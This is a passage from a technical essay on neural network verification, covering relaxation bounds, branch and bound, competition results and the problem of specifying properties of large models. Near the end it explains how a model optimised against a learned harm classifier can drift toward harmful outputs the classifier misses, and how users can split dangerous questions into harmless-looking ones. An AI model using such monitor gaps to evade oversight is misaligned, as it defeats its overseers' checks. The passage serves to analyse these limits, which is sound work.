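The paper called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and optimising over convex sets is comparatively easy. The barrier applies to one family of methods, and the paper listed ways around it, such as considering how neurons in the same layer interact.

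### Bounding several neurons together

The joint constraint $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 1$ got past the barrier on the small network, but checking it required considering four activation patterns, and a joint constraint on k neurons can involve $2^k$. According to Müller and colleagues, computing the tightest joint constraints for a whole layer takes time exponential in the number of neurons, so their verifier, PRIMA, works with overlapping groups of three to five. It uses only some of the possible groups, since a layer of 100 neurons contains 161,700 groups of three. PRIMA certified up to 14% more images than earlier tools on ReLU networks. It also took only a few minutes to verify a self-driving car steering network with more than 100,000 neurons.

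*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) instead relaxes one ReLU at a time, but it uses each of the ReLU's inputs separately, while the triangle uses only their sum. This also works on the small network, where $h_1 \le 1 + x_2$ and $h_2 \le 1 - x_2$ whatever the pattern, and adding the two gives $y \le 2$. The number of such constraints grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a verifier has to find the few that help.

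Recent work confirms that more joint constraints are not always better. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, ran 344 robustness questions on small digit classifiers with a limit of just under four hours each. They added three kinds of starting bounds to the same exact verifier:

| Starting bounds | Questions settled | Average time when settled |
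|---|---|---|
| One neuron at a time | 202 | 751 seconds |
| Joint bounds for two or three chosen neurons | 301 | 619 seconds |
| Joint bounds for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 seconds |

On a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, the version with joint bounds for nearly all neurons settled none of 100 questions. Shmuel and Katz wrote that version themselves as a stand-in for existing multi-neuron methods, so a more optimised tool might do better. But the number of constraints their method computes grows quickly with group size. It is $3^d - 2d - 1$ for a group of d neurons, which is 4 for a pair, 20 for three neurons and 72 for four.

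Could a verifier with unlimited patience make its joint constraints so good that the bounds became exact for every network? Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that it could not. Their example is a network whose first part produces two numbers, $u_1$ and $u_2$. The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both possible, but the pair halfway between them, (1, 1), is not. The second part computes

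$$|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$$

The smallest value over the pairs that can occur is 1. But a convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain (1, 1), where the value is 0. So every layer-by-layer relaxation returns a lower bound of 0 or less, however many neurons it covers at once. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 raises the error to at least 1,000.

Relaxations that span several layers can also give loose bounds. A designer can insert layers that just pass their inputs on between two parts of a network, until the parts are too far apart for the relaxation to cover both. Mao and colleagues show that even a relaxation spanning 99% of a network's layers at a time gives arbitrarily loose bounds on some network.

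Even with this theorem, splitting the inputs into enough small pieces makes the bounds exact, but that again means many cases. Any network can also be rewritten as an equivalent one that a layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. However, the paper's rewriting adds neurons that clip the output to its true range, so it requires knowing that range beforehand. The theorem shows only that bad networks exist for each relaxation, not how common they are, so for the typical case we have to look at experiments.

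Chiu and colleagues provide some from November 2026. They consider changes to an image measured by ordinary Euclidean distance, so the allowed inputs form a ball. Methods like α-CROWN enclose the ball in a box, and the corners of a box in n dimensions lie $\sqrt{n}$ times as far out as the surface of the ball. For an image with 784 pixels that is a factor of 28. The new method keeps track of how each layer turns and stretches the ball, which preserves some of the links between neurons. The results below are for one classifier of small colour photographs, trained on attacked images:

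| Method | Images certified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 0.5% | 2.5 seconds |
| α-CROWN's bounds with case splitting (β-CROWN) | 12.5% | 122 seconds |
| New method | 39.5% | 25 seconds |
| New method with case splitting | 49% | 49 seconds |

Attacks show that no sound method could certify more than 63.5% of the images on this network. The large improvement over the fast bounds came from better geometry. It also shows how loose those bounds were, since α-CROWN certified only one image in 200.

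### Attention and softmax

Large language models are transformers, which are built around attention. For each word, the network computes a score for every word it can use, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of numbers computed from those words. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, which is linear and causes no error, but attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which none of the earlier examples did.

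Take two numbers a and b, each between −1 and 1. The tightest linear constraints on their product are

$$ab \ge a + b - 1, \quad ab \ge -a - b - 1, \quad ab \le a - b + 1, \quad ab \le b - a + 1$$

At a = b = 0 the product is 0, but the constraints allow anything from −1 to 1. In general, the error at the centre is a quarter of the width of a's range times the width of b's. Doubling both ranges quadruples this error, whereas doubling a ReLU's input range only doubles the largest gap in its triangle. An attention score adds up many such products. With 64 of them, the constraints allow any score from −64 to 64 at a point where the true score is 0.

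The constraints here also omit links between the quantities. If a and b are the same number, their product is a square and cannot be negative, yet the constraints still allow −1.

Softmax, the function that turns the scores into weights, makes matters worse. For two words with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the weight of the first is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}$$

If both scores lie between −1 and 1, each weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. An interval calculation that bounds each weight separately must allow both to be 0.88, which adds up to 1.76, although the weights always sum to 1. The network then multiplies these weights by other varying quantities and passes the result to the next attention layer.

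Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, tighten the bounds on the products with adjustable constraints. One of their two methods mixes known linear bounds in variable proportions. In the example above, mixing the two upper bounds in proportions t and 1 − t gives

$$ab \le 1 + (2t - 1)(b - a)$$

and the verifier can pick the t that suits the property. The other method encloses the product between two quadratic curves and takes tangents to them. Both beat the previous standard, which minimised a particular average gap, presumably because the smallest average error is not always the smallest error where the proof needs it. The new bounds certified many robustness questions that earlier methods could not, and their advantage grew with the depth of the network. That is encouraging, but it also means that the older bounds were getting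 worse with every layer. The products are still there, and so is the exchange of exact behaviour for linear constraints.

### Training networks to be easy to bound

A developer can also change the network itself to make it easier to verify, by including the bound in the training objective. The optimiser then searches for weights that fit the data and also keep the relaxation tight. This is called certified training, and it is the best practical response to loose bounds.

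Salman and colleagues included such networks in their experiments. One had the same two layers of 100 neurons as the digit classifier above, and its training penalised a triangle-based bound at ε = 0.1. The fast bound left 18.3% of images uncertified and the best triangle bound left 17.2%, while the exact figure was 14.5%. At the same ε, the fast bound left 71.3% uncertified on the network trained on attacked images. The exact solver also finished within its time limit on the networks trained for certification, but it often ran out of time on the others.

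Certified training makes a network less accurate on ordinary inputs. The certified-trained network misread 4.1% of unaltered digits, compared with 2.1% for the one with ordinary training. Training for ε = 0.3 raised this error rate to 39.2%. These are small networks from 2019, so the results are better evidence that accuracy falls than of how much it falls today.

In the 2026 experiments by Chiu and colleagues, some networks were trained with a related technique that limits the Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. A very simple verifier bounds this constant by multiplying the constants of all the layers. If each of ten layers stretches distances by a factor of at most 1.1, the whole network stretches them by a factor of at most 2.6. If each layer's limit is 3, the product is 59,049 and the bound is useless. The verifier certified between 29%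 and 77.5% of images on the nine networks trained this way, in about a second or less per image, and none on the five others.

With the best method in the paper, the certified share on those nine networks came within 2 percentage points of the upper limit set by attacks. Loose bounds are therefore almost no longer the obstacle for small image classifiers with the right training. On the six photograph classifiers among the nine, the network's answer was wrong or could be changed by an attack for between 27.5% and 53% of images, and even a perfect verifier could not certify those images.

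Certified training also limits what a network can compute, at least if the bounds must be exact. Mao and colleagues discuss a 2024 result by Baader and others showing that no ReLU network computing the larger of two numbers has exact triangle bounds. One natural version, $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ with inputs between 0 and 1, gets an upper bound of 1.5 although its true maximum is 1. Inexact bounds can still be useful, but taking a maximum is about the simplest decision a network can make, and a large model makes many such decisions.

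The reply is weaker for an existing language model. Certified training changes the weights, so a developer has to retrain the model and compute a bound at every training step. It also requires a formal property to train for, and the successes above all concern small changes to images. Making proofs easier to write would not avoid the retraining or supply the property.

### Why a proof in Lean does not tighten the bound

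An AI prover could easily write out the triangle argument for the small network in Lean. It would state three inequalities for each ReLU and add them up to conclude that y ≤ 3, and the kernel would accept the proof. This removes the risk that a bug in the verifier produced a wrong bound, but the bound is still 3, which is too loose to show that y ≤ 2.5.

On a network this small, an AI prover would probably abandon the triangles and find the better argument, that $h_1 \le 1 + x_2$ and $h_2 \le 1 - x_2$. On a network with 100,000 neurons, it would have to find which of an enormous number of possible joint constraints matter. Multi-neuron verifiers already spend their computing time on that search, though an AI might design a better way to do it. A prover that only formalises triangle arguments can do no better than the best triangle bound, which Salman and colleagues have already computed using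 22 processor-years.

Mao and colleagues had all their theorems formalised in Lean with a tool called Paper Formalizer. Lean's kernel has therefore verified that every fixed convex relaxation is badly wrong on some network, but this does not make the bounds any tighter.

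## Why exact verification takes so much solver time

The best triangle bound for the small network is 3, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. An exact verifier tightens the bound by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one. Within a case, some ReLUs are known to be on or off, so the verifier can replace their triangles with exact linear equations. This method, called branch and bound, can settle any question of this kind about a ReLU network given enough time, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

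### Branch and bound on the small network

The search has four steps:

1. Compute a fast bound for the whole problem, and stop if it proves the property.
2. Otherwise pick an unstable neuron and make two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
3. Bound each case, and drop every case in which the bound proves the property.
4. Split the remaining cases again, until none is left or a counterexample turns up.

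The search must end, because a case with no unstable neurons left is linear and a solver can find its exact maximum.

For the small network, step 1 gives y ≤ 3, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it picks $h_1$. If $h_1$ is off, y equals $h_2$, which is at most 2, and the case is settled. If $h_1$ is on, it equals $x_1 + x_2$ exactly, but $h_2$ still has its triangle:

$$y \le (x_1 + x_2) + \left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1\right) = \frac{3x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1$$

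At (1, 1) the right side is 3, so splitting $h_1$ hasn't improved the bound in this case. The real output at that point is 2 because $h_2$ is 0, but the triangle for $h_2$ allows it to be 1. The verifier therefore has to split $h_2$ as well.

| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing split | $x_1 + 2$ | 3 | No |
| $h_1$ off | $(x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$ | 2 | Yes |
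| $h_1$ on | $(3x_1 + x_2)/2 + 1$ | 3 | No |
| $h_1$ on, $h_2$ on | $2x_1$ | 2 | Yes |
| $h_1$ on, $h_2$ off | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | Yes |

The three settled cases cover the whole square, so y ≤ 2.5 holds everywhere. The network has four activation patterns, but one bound settled both patterns in which $h_1$ is off. On a larger network, a single bound can settle billions of patterns, which is the only reason the method is practical.

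The number of cases also depends on the order of the splits. Suppose the network had a third input $x_3$, also between −1 and 1, and its output included the extra term 0.01 × ReLU($x_3$). This neuron can add at most 0.01 to the output, so the three cases above would still prove the property. But a verifier that split this neuron first would have to repeat the three cases in each half, for a total of six. With ten such neurons split first, there would be 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 cases.

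Verifiers use rules of thumb to guess which split will help most. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) first runs an exact local search for the input where the network comes closest to breaking the property, then favours splits that match the activation pattern at that input. In the paper's experiments, this tightened the bounds faster than a standard rule did.

A verifier can also split the inputs, which again takes three cases for the small network. When $x_1$ is at most 0, the triangle bound is 4/3. When $x_1$ is at least 0, the bound is 8/3, and splitting $x_2$ at 0 lowers it to exactly 2.5 in both halves. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. A small colour photograph has 3,072 input values, and cutting the range of each in half once would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes. PyRAT, a French verifier, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

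### Forty copies side by side

Suppose we put k separate copies of the small network side by side, each with its own two inputs, and add up their outputs. The property to prove is that the total is at most 2.5k. This is true because each copy's output is at most 2, so the total is at most 2k.

A verifier that splits neurons and uses triangle bounds starts with a bound of 3 for each copy, or 3k in total. To bring a copy's bound down from 3 to 2, it has to resolve that copy into the three cases in the table. If it has resolved r copies, the bound on the total is

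$$2r + 3(k - r) = 3k - r$$

This is at most 2.5k only when r is at least k/2. So the verifier must resolve half of the copies on every path through the search. Each resolved copy multiplies the number of cases by three, because every case for one copy has to be combined with every case for the others. For even k, the total is

$$3^{k/2}$$

| Copies | ReLUs | Cases | Time at a million cases per second |
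|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Almost none |
| 20 | 40 | 59,049 | 0.06 seconds |
| 40 | 80 | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |
| 80 | 160 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 385,000 years |

No choice of splits avoids this, because every path has to resolve half of the copies. Forty copies have $2^{80}$ activation patterns, about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and the bounds let branch and bound check only one case for every 350 trillion of them. That still leaves 3.5 billion cases for only 80 neurons. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only twelve more copies in the same time.

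The example is artificial, and a proof that dealt with each copy separately would be far shorter. But real networks resemble it in that many neurons each add a little error to the bound, and the verifier has to remove the error from a large share of them before it can prove the property.

Some verifiers pass the whole problem to a mixed-integer programming solver, which represents each unstable ReLU by a variable that is either 0 or 1. These solvers use branch and bound internally. Li, Kazi and colleagues found that the solvers' running time grew exponentially with the number of these variables.

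### Logic puzzles made of ReLUs

A better algorithm might handle the copies easily, but probably no algorithm is fast on every network. Verifying ReLU networks is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or c" and "not a or b or d". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true.

Two small arrangements of ReLUs turn any such formula into a network. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. The first arrangement detects inputs that are neither:

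$$x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$$

Up to x = 0.5, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is x. Above 0.5, the result is x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. The result therefore rises from 0 to a peak of 0.5 and then falls back to 0, and it is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

The second arrangement computes "a or b or c":

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$$

If all three variables are 0, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one of them is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. For "not a", the network uses 1 − a in place of a.

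The network sums the first kind of result over all variables to give an output $y_2$, and the second kind over all $m$ clauses to give $y_1$. An input with $y_2 = 0$ and $y_1 = m$ assigns true or false to each variable in a way that satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that proves no such input exists has proved that the formula cannot be satisfied. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

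The 2017 paper by Guy Katz and colleagues that introduced the verifier Reluplex used this kind of argument to show that the problem is NP-complete. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later corrected flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. If one does, a solver that knows the right activation pattern can confirm it quickly by solving a linear problem. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose positive answers can be confirmed quickly. No known algorithm solves any of them in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although AI systems found a much faster algorithm for one of them, 3-SAT, in 2026.

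NP-completeness is a worst-case result. It means some networks are very hard to verify unless every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm, but it doesn't show that the networks people train are among them. Even networks built from logic formulas can be manageable. The annual competition for verifiers includes 100 networks made from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, half of them satisfiable. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools settled all 100 in 2025. A verifier can stop at the first counterexample it finds, but a proof has to cover every case. In 2025, PyRAT found all 50 satisfying inputs but proved only 9 of the other 50 formulas unsatisfiable.

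### The aircraft networks in 2017 and now

The best record of progress comes from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. It has 45 networks, each with five inputs, about 13,000 weights and 300 ReLUs in six layers. Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 checks.

In the original experiments, Reluplex took from seconds to days per question, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per question. Three tools answered all 186 questions within that limit in 2025, and three did in 2026. One of the 2025 tools, nnenum, answered several questions in under two seconds each on a machine without a graphics processor.

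These questions still need case splitting. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) included a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries the fast bounds of CROWN and α-CROWN, but never splits a case. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties, while the best tools proved all 139.

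Within nine years, a benchmark that once took days became routine. But its networks are tiny by current standards, and they have only five inputs, so it is practical to split the input ranges too.

### What the competition results show

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. Teams submit questions as well as tools, and the organisers run every tool on cloud computers that cost the same to rent. In 2025 and 2026, each team could choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, or one with 8 or 32 virtual processors and a single graphics processor with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. Ten of the thirteen tools in 2026 used a graphics processor.

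Under the rules, the time limits for all the questions in a benchmark should normally add up to no more than six hours. That allows, for example, 100 questions with a limit of 3.6 minutes each. In 2026 the average limit per question ranged from 20 seconds for small text classifiers to an hour in the Collins Aerospace benchmark, which has only six questions.

α,β-CROWN, which combines the fast bounds of α-CROWN with branch and bound, won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. In 2025, at least one tool could handle each benchmark.

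These high scores partly reflect the choice of questions. Teams that propose benchmarks often shrink or simplify the networks first, because a question that no tool can answer is of little use in a competition. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and the object detector has a much smaller core than the original. But some benchmarks leave out the easy questions. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses small colour photographs in 100 classes, the proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could certify.

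On that benchmark, with 100 seconds per question, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 129 of 200 questions in 2025 and 160 in 2026. (Another tool, NNV, reported 190 proofs in 2025, but the organisers counted 19 of them as wrong when they allowed for tiny rounding differences.) Results did not improve on a set of 180 questions about classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons, where the best tool settled 153 in 2025 and 152 in 2026. The time limit there is only about 30 seconds, because the proposers want to encourage fast verification. They warn that a single question can otherwise take several days.

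A benchmark proposed in 2026 uses networks that certified training has already made easier to verify. In an initial run, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers. It timed out on 2,994 of them, and those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing. Widening the network raised the number of timeouts from 658 to 1,433 out of 10,000 in one pair with the same training data and ε, but made almost no difference in another pair.

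The competition then used 60 of these questions, chosen to include many slow ones. The winner settled 38, proving 27 properties and finding 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple found the same 11 counterexamples but proved no properties.

Results for the whole main track have a similar pattern:

| Tool (2026) | Counterexamples found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |

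SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. It ran without a graphics processor, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the computing goes into proofs, as one would expect if only proofs require the long search through cases.

Hard questions also do not have to come from complicated behaviour. A benchmark called ReluSplitter takes a network and rewrites it so that it computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons. For instance, a ReLU whose input z always lies between 1 and 3 simply outputs z. So does the expression

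$$2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - z)$$

but both of its ReLUs are unstable. In 2025 the best tool settled 78% of the questions in this benchmark, and the second-best settled 35%. The difficulty therefore depends on how the weights represent a function as well as on the function itself, and ordinary training does nothing to keep that representation simple.

### Where people's labour goes

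Nobody writes a proof during the competition. Each team supplies a script that takes a network file, a specification file and a time limit, and the organisers run it thousands of times. People are involved only before the run, when they build the tool and tune its settings.

AI can reduce that labour. The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, a verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track, only 56 fewer than the winner, and beat tools that research groups had developed for years. But Vibecheck mostly combines known methods, including the same kinds of bounds and its own version of branch and bound on a graphics processor. It had nearly the same limits as the winner, and on the certified-training benchmark it settled 33 of the 60 questions.

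### Getting more out of each bound

Progress since 2017 has come partly from faster hardware and partly from better algorithms. For example, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which is part of α,β-CROWN, uses a bound that is too weak to verify a whole region to rule out some of that region.

The small network shows how this can work. The first triangle bound, $y \le x_1 + 2$, fails for the whole square but proves the property wherever $x_1 \le 0.5$. The verifier can clip that part away and look only at $x_1$ between 0.5 and 1. There, both ReLUs have inputs between −0.5 and 2, so their triangles are smaller, and the new bound is

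$$y \le 1.6x_1 + 0.8 \le 2.4$$

This proves the property without splitting a single neuron. Clipping replaced three cases with one extra bound.

With several copies side by side, the gain disappears at the start of the search. For four copies, the first bound on the total is the sum of the four $x_1$ values plus 8. The property requires a total of at most 10, so the bound proves it wherever the four values sum to 2 or less. But if three of them are 1, the sum exceeds 2 whenever the fourth is above −1. The verifier therefore cannot shorten the range of any single input and has to split neurons first.

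On real problems the gain lies somewhere in between. α,β-CROWN's developers told the 2025 competition that clipping had cut both the size of the problem and the total running time by more than half on networks that serve as Lyapunov functions, which show that a controlled machine, such as a drone, settles back into a stable state. *Clip-and-Verify* also reports tighter bounds on several benchmarks and large reductions in the number of cases. Halving the time is valuable, but in the example with k copies, adding two more copies would more than cancel the saving.

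Larger gains are possible when a problem has a structure that the verifier can use. In *FOCUSBRANCH*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether an image classifier's answer stays the same when an attacker may change any five pixels to any value. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so there are about 2.4 trillion sets of five. Their verifier can check many sets at once. For example, it might choose one pixel and compute a single bound for all the sets that contain it. If the bound proves that the answer stays the same, the verifier has checked billions of sets in one step. If not, it chooses a second pixel and computes a bound for the sets that contain both.

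The results for five changed pixels were:

| Networks | Verified by FocusBranch | Average time | Verified by the best earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 87.2% | 75 seconds | 42.5% |
| Convolutional | 85.9% | 151 seconds | 61.4% |

A huge number of cases can therefore be manageable, but it becomes a problem when the bounds are too loose to settle many cases together. FocusBranch also needed a new way of dividing up the problem and new formulas for bounding each part.

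### The largest verified networks and language models

The number of weights in a verified network means little without the property. The following results from 2025 are for α,β-CROWN:

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | The class is right for every point in a box around a sentence and its rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Rules about the advice in given flight situations | 186 of 186 |
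| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The class stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photograph classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | The class stays the same under small changes to the image | 129 of 200 |
| VGG16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The class stays the same when chosen pixels, from one to all of them, change within set limits | 18 of 18 |

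"Settled" includes refutations. In the sentence benchmark, for example, 647 of the 1,080 properties turned out to be false.

The tool has a perfect score on VGG16, the largest network in the table, but failed on more than a third of the questions about transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. One reason is that some of the VGG16 questions let only a single pixel change, which probably leaves most neurons stable. The transformer questions also exclude images that a simple bound could certify or an attack could break, so only the difficult ones remain. Attention also makes the bounds looser.

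Leading developers now rarely publish the sizes of their models, but Moonshot's Kimi K2, a downloadable language model from 2025, has about a trillion weights. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. Those two transformers also classify only about 60% of ordinary test photographs correctly, even with just ten classes to choose from.

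Even for the sentence classifiers, which look like the closest thing in the table to a verified language model, the verifier examines only a small network with 128 ReLUs. The language model itself, Sentence-BERT, is not verified. It turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small network sorts these lists into two classes, for instance according to whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. The proof applies to every list in a box that contains the lists for the original sentence and a set of rewordings, so it does not cover a rewording that Sentence-BERT places outside the box.

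## Why the properties people want of large models are hard to specify

A verifier needs a specification. For the small network it was y ≤ 2.5, and in the benchmarks it was a range of pixel values or flight data together with a condition on the output. The properties people want of large models usually can't serve as specifications for existing verifiers. Some, such as never giving harmful advice, have no definition in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. Others, such as never printing a certain password, are easy to define but cover more inputs than any known method can handle.

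### From sensor readings to pedestrians

The engineers who designed the ACAS Xu aircraft software wrote rules for its networks themselves. Cordeiro and colleagues give one of them: if the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards one's own, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The five inputs are measurements of distance, angle and speed, so "directly ahead" is simply a range of angles. The whole rule has the form

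$$l_i \le x_i \le u_i \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, 5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s_{\text{clear}} > \min(s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4)$$

Here $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the limits on each measurement, $s_{\text{clear}}$ is the score for "clear of conflict", and the other four scores are for weak and strong left and right turns. The network gives the advice with the lowest score, so the inequality rules out the forbidden advice. Verifiers can now check whether such a property holds within two minutes.

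Sometimes a specification can even connect a network to what happens on a road. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, consider a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a wind blowing from the side. At each time step a small network receives two sensor readings, the car's current distance from the centre line, r, and the previous one, r′. It outputs a change in sideways velocity, c. The wind speed shifts by at most 1 metre per step and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The aim is that the car never leaves the road, and it is enough if the network satisfies

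$$|c + 2r - r'| < 1.25$$

whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre.

The expression between the bars predicts the car's next position. The car has moved by r − r′ since the last reading, so with no steering and the same wind it would next be at r + (r − r′) = 2r − r′, and c is the steering correction. A shift in the wind can make this prediction wrong by 1 metre. Sensor errors can add 0.75 metres, because r counts twice and r′ once. The car therefore ends up less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 metres from the centre, which keeps it on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the same argument applies to the next step.

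Daggitt and colleagues proved the part about the car in the proof assistant Agda and left the condition on the network to an automatic verifier. The network receives readings scaled from metres to numbers between 0 and 1, so −3.25 metres becomes 0.09375. Their compiler handles this difference, which they call the embedding gap, by automatically translating the condition into two lists of five inequalities each.

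Now replace the position sensor with a camera. The inputs are then the colour values of pixels, and no known formula picks out the images taken 3.25 metres from the centre line. "Recognises every pedestrian" has the same problem:

$$\forall x:\; \mathrm{Pedestrian}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{“pedestrian”}$$

This specification is incomplete until someone defines Pedestrian(x). It must be true for exactly those arrays of pixels that show a pedestrian, including one who is in the rain, half hidden by a van or wearing a costume. Anyone who could write that definition could use it to detect pedestrians and would not need to train a network.

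There is also no formula for the images that a camera will actually produce. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a network need not behave in any particular way on random noise it will never receive, so a specification should cover only realistic inputs. In most cases nobody can define those inputs precisely, so specifications usually cover a small region around each training example instead.

The text of a model's answers isn't enough to determine whether the model meets the requirement "never helps someone build a weapon". The same paragraph of chemistry could help a student pass an exam or give a bomb-maker the missing step, and a patient user could split one dangerous question into twenty that look harmless. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses the similar case of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many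 facts about the world, so a robust definition would need a very detailed model of that world. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verification would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

### Using a second network as the definition

A developer could train another network, J, to recognise harmful responses and define harm as whatever J flags. If J outputs 1 for "harmful" and 0 otherwise, the specification is

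$$\forall x:\; J(x, f(x)) = 0$$

This is a proper formula. Dalrymple and colleagues include the general idea among their ways of writing specifications, with logic at the top level and neural networks defining the human concepts. A verifier could in principle work on such a formula, but would have to bound two networks instead of one.

But a proof would only show that J never flags the model's outputs. If J misses dangerous instructions written in verse, the formula can be true of a model that produces them. Ruling this out would require a proof that J classifies harm correctly, which requires the definition of harm that J was meant to replace.

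Training can widen the gap. If developers keep adjusting the model until the proof succeeds, they may push it towards the harmful responses that J accepts. The general reason is Goodhart's law. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain, a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to hold up against a system that is good at planning.

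### Local robustness as a stand-in

Local robustness can be specified without defining what a 7 is. A person labels one image as a 7, and the specification rests on the assumption that small changes to the pixels leave it a 7. But people want a network that reads digits as they do, and a locally robust network can still fail at this.

Shifting a handwritten digit one pixel to the right makes no visible difference to a human reader, but it may change some pixels along the edges of the strokes from 0 to 1, which is ten times as much as ε = 0.1 allows. A proof of robustness at that ε doesn't cover the shifted image or the same digit in someone else's handwriting.

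A network can also violate the formal property without making a mistake. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows an image of a 0 that the verifier α,β-CROWN altered until the network classified it as a 6. The altered image does look like a 6, and a domain expert would accept either answer, but the verifier reports a counterexample.

To find out how common this is, Afzal and colleagues ran the verifier on 1,000 images of digits and 1,000 small colour photographs, with ε = 0.03. They could not ask an expert about every counterexample, so they used a group of other networks. For digits there were nine, and a label counted as acceptable if at least three of them chose it. For photographs there were thirteen, and at least four had to agree. The researchers then checked the group's judgements by eye for one network of each type:

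| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| Not real errors, according to the group of networks | 48 | 12 |
| Not real errors, after the check by eye | 79 (11%) | 35 (6%) |
| Cases that the group judged wrongly | 57 (8%) | 31 (5%) |

In this test, about nine in ten formal violations on digits were also mistakes by human judgment. Robustness is therefore a decent stand-in for that judgment at this ε, although the researchers did the checking themselves and people could disagree about some of the images. When Afzal and colleagues changed the property to allow any label they found acceptable, the number of digit images proved robust rose only from 294 to 307.

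The last row of the table is also a small test of using other networks as the definition. The group was wrong about 8% of the digit cases, on a task where any literate adult can check the answer. Judging whether a conversation helps someone build a weapon is much harder, and checking by eye would be less conclusive.

Closeness between inputs is a worse guide to meaning for language than for images. Adding the word "not" to an instruction reverses it. Researchers have verified robustness to lists of word substitutions, but *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) calls these "toy specifications" and says they are not useful for language models that serve the public.

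### A property that is easy to write down

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a language model never reveals a certain password, K, in reply to a prompt of 20 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. If V is the set of all tokens, the specification is

$$\forall x \in V^{20}:\; K \text{ does not occur in } f(x)$$

Everything in this formula has an exact meaning. But if the model knows 100,000 tokens, each of the 20 positions can hold any of them, and the number of prompts is

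$$(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$$

Trying every 20-token prompt at a billion billion per second would take $10^{82}$ seconds, while the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but a proof must cover them because an attacker can type gibberish too. Twenty tokens is only about 15 English words, and people now give models whole books.

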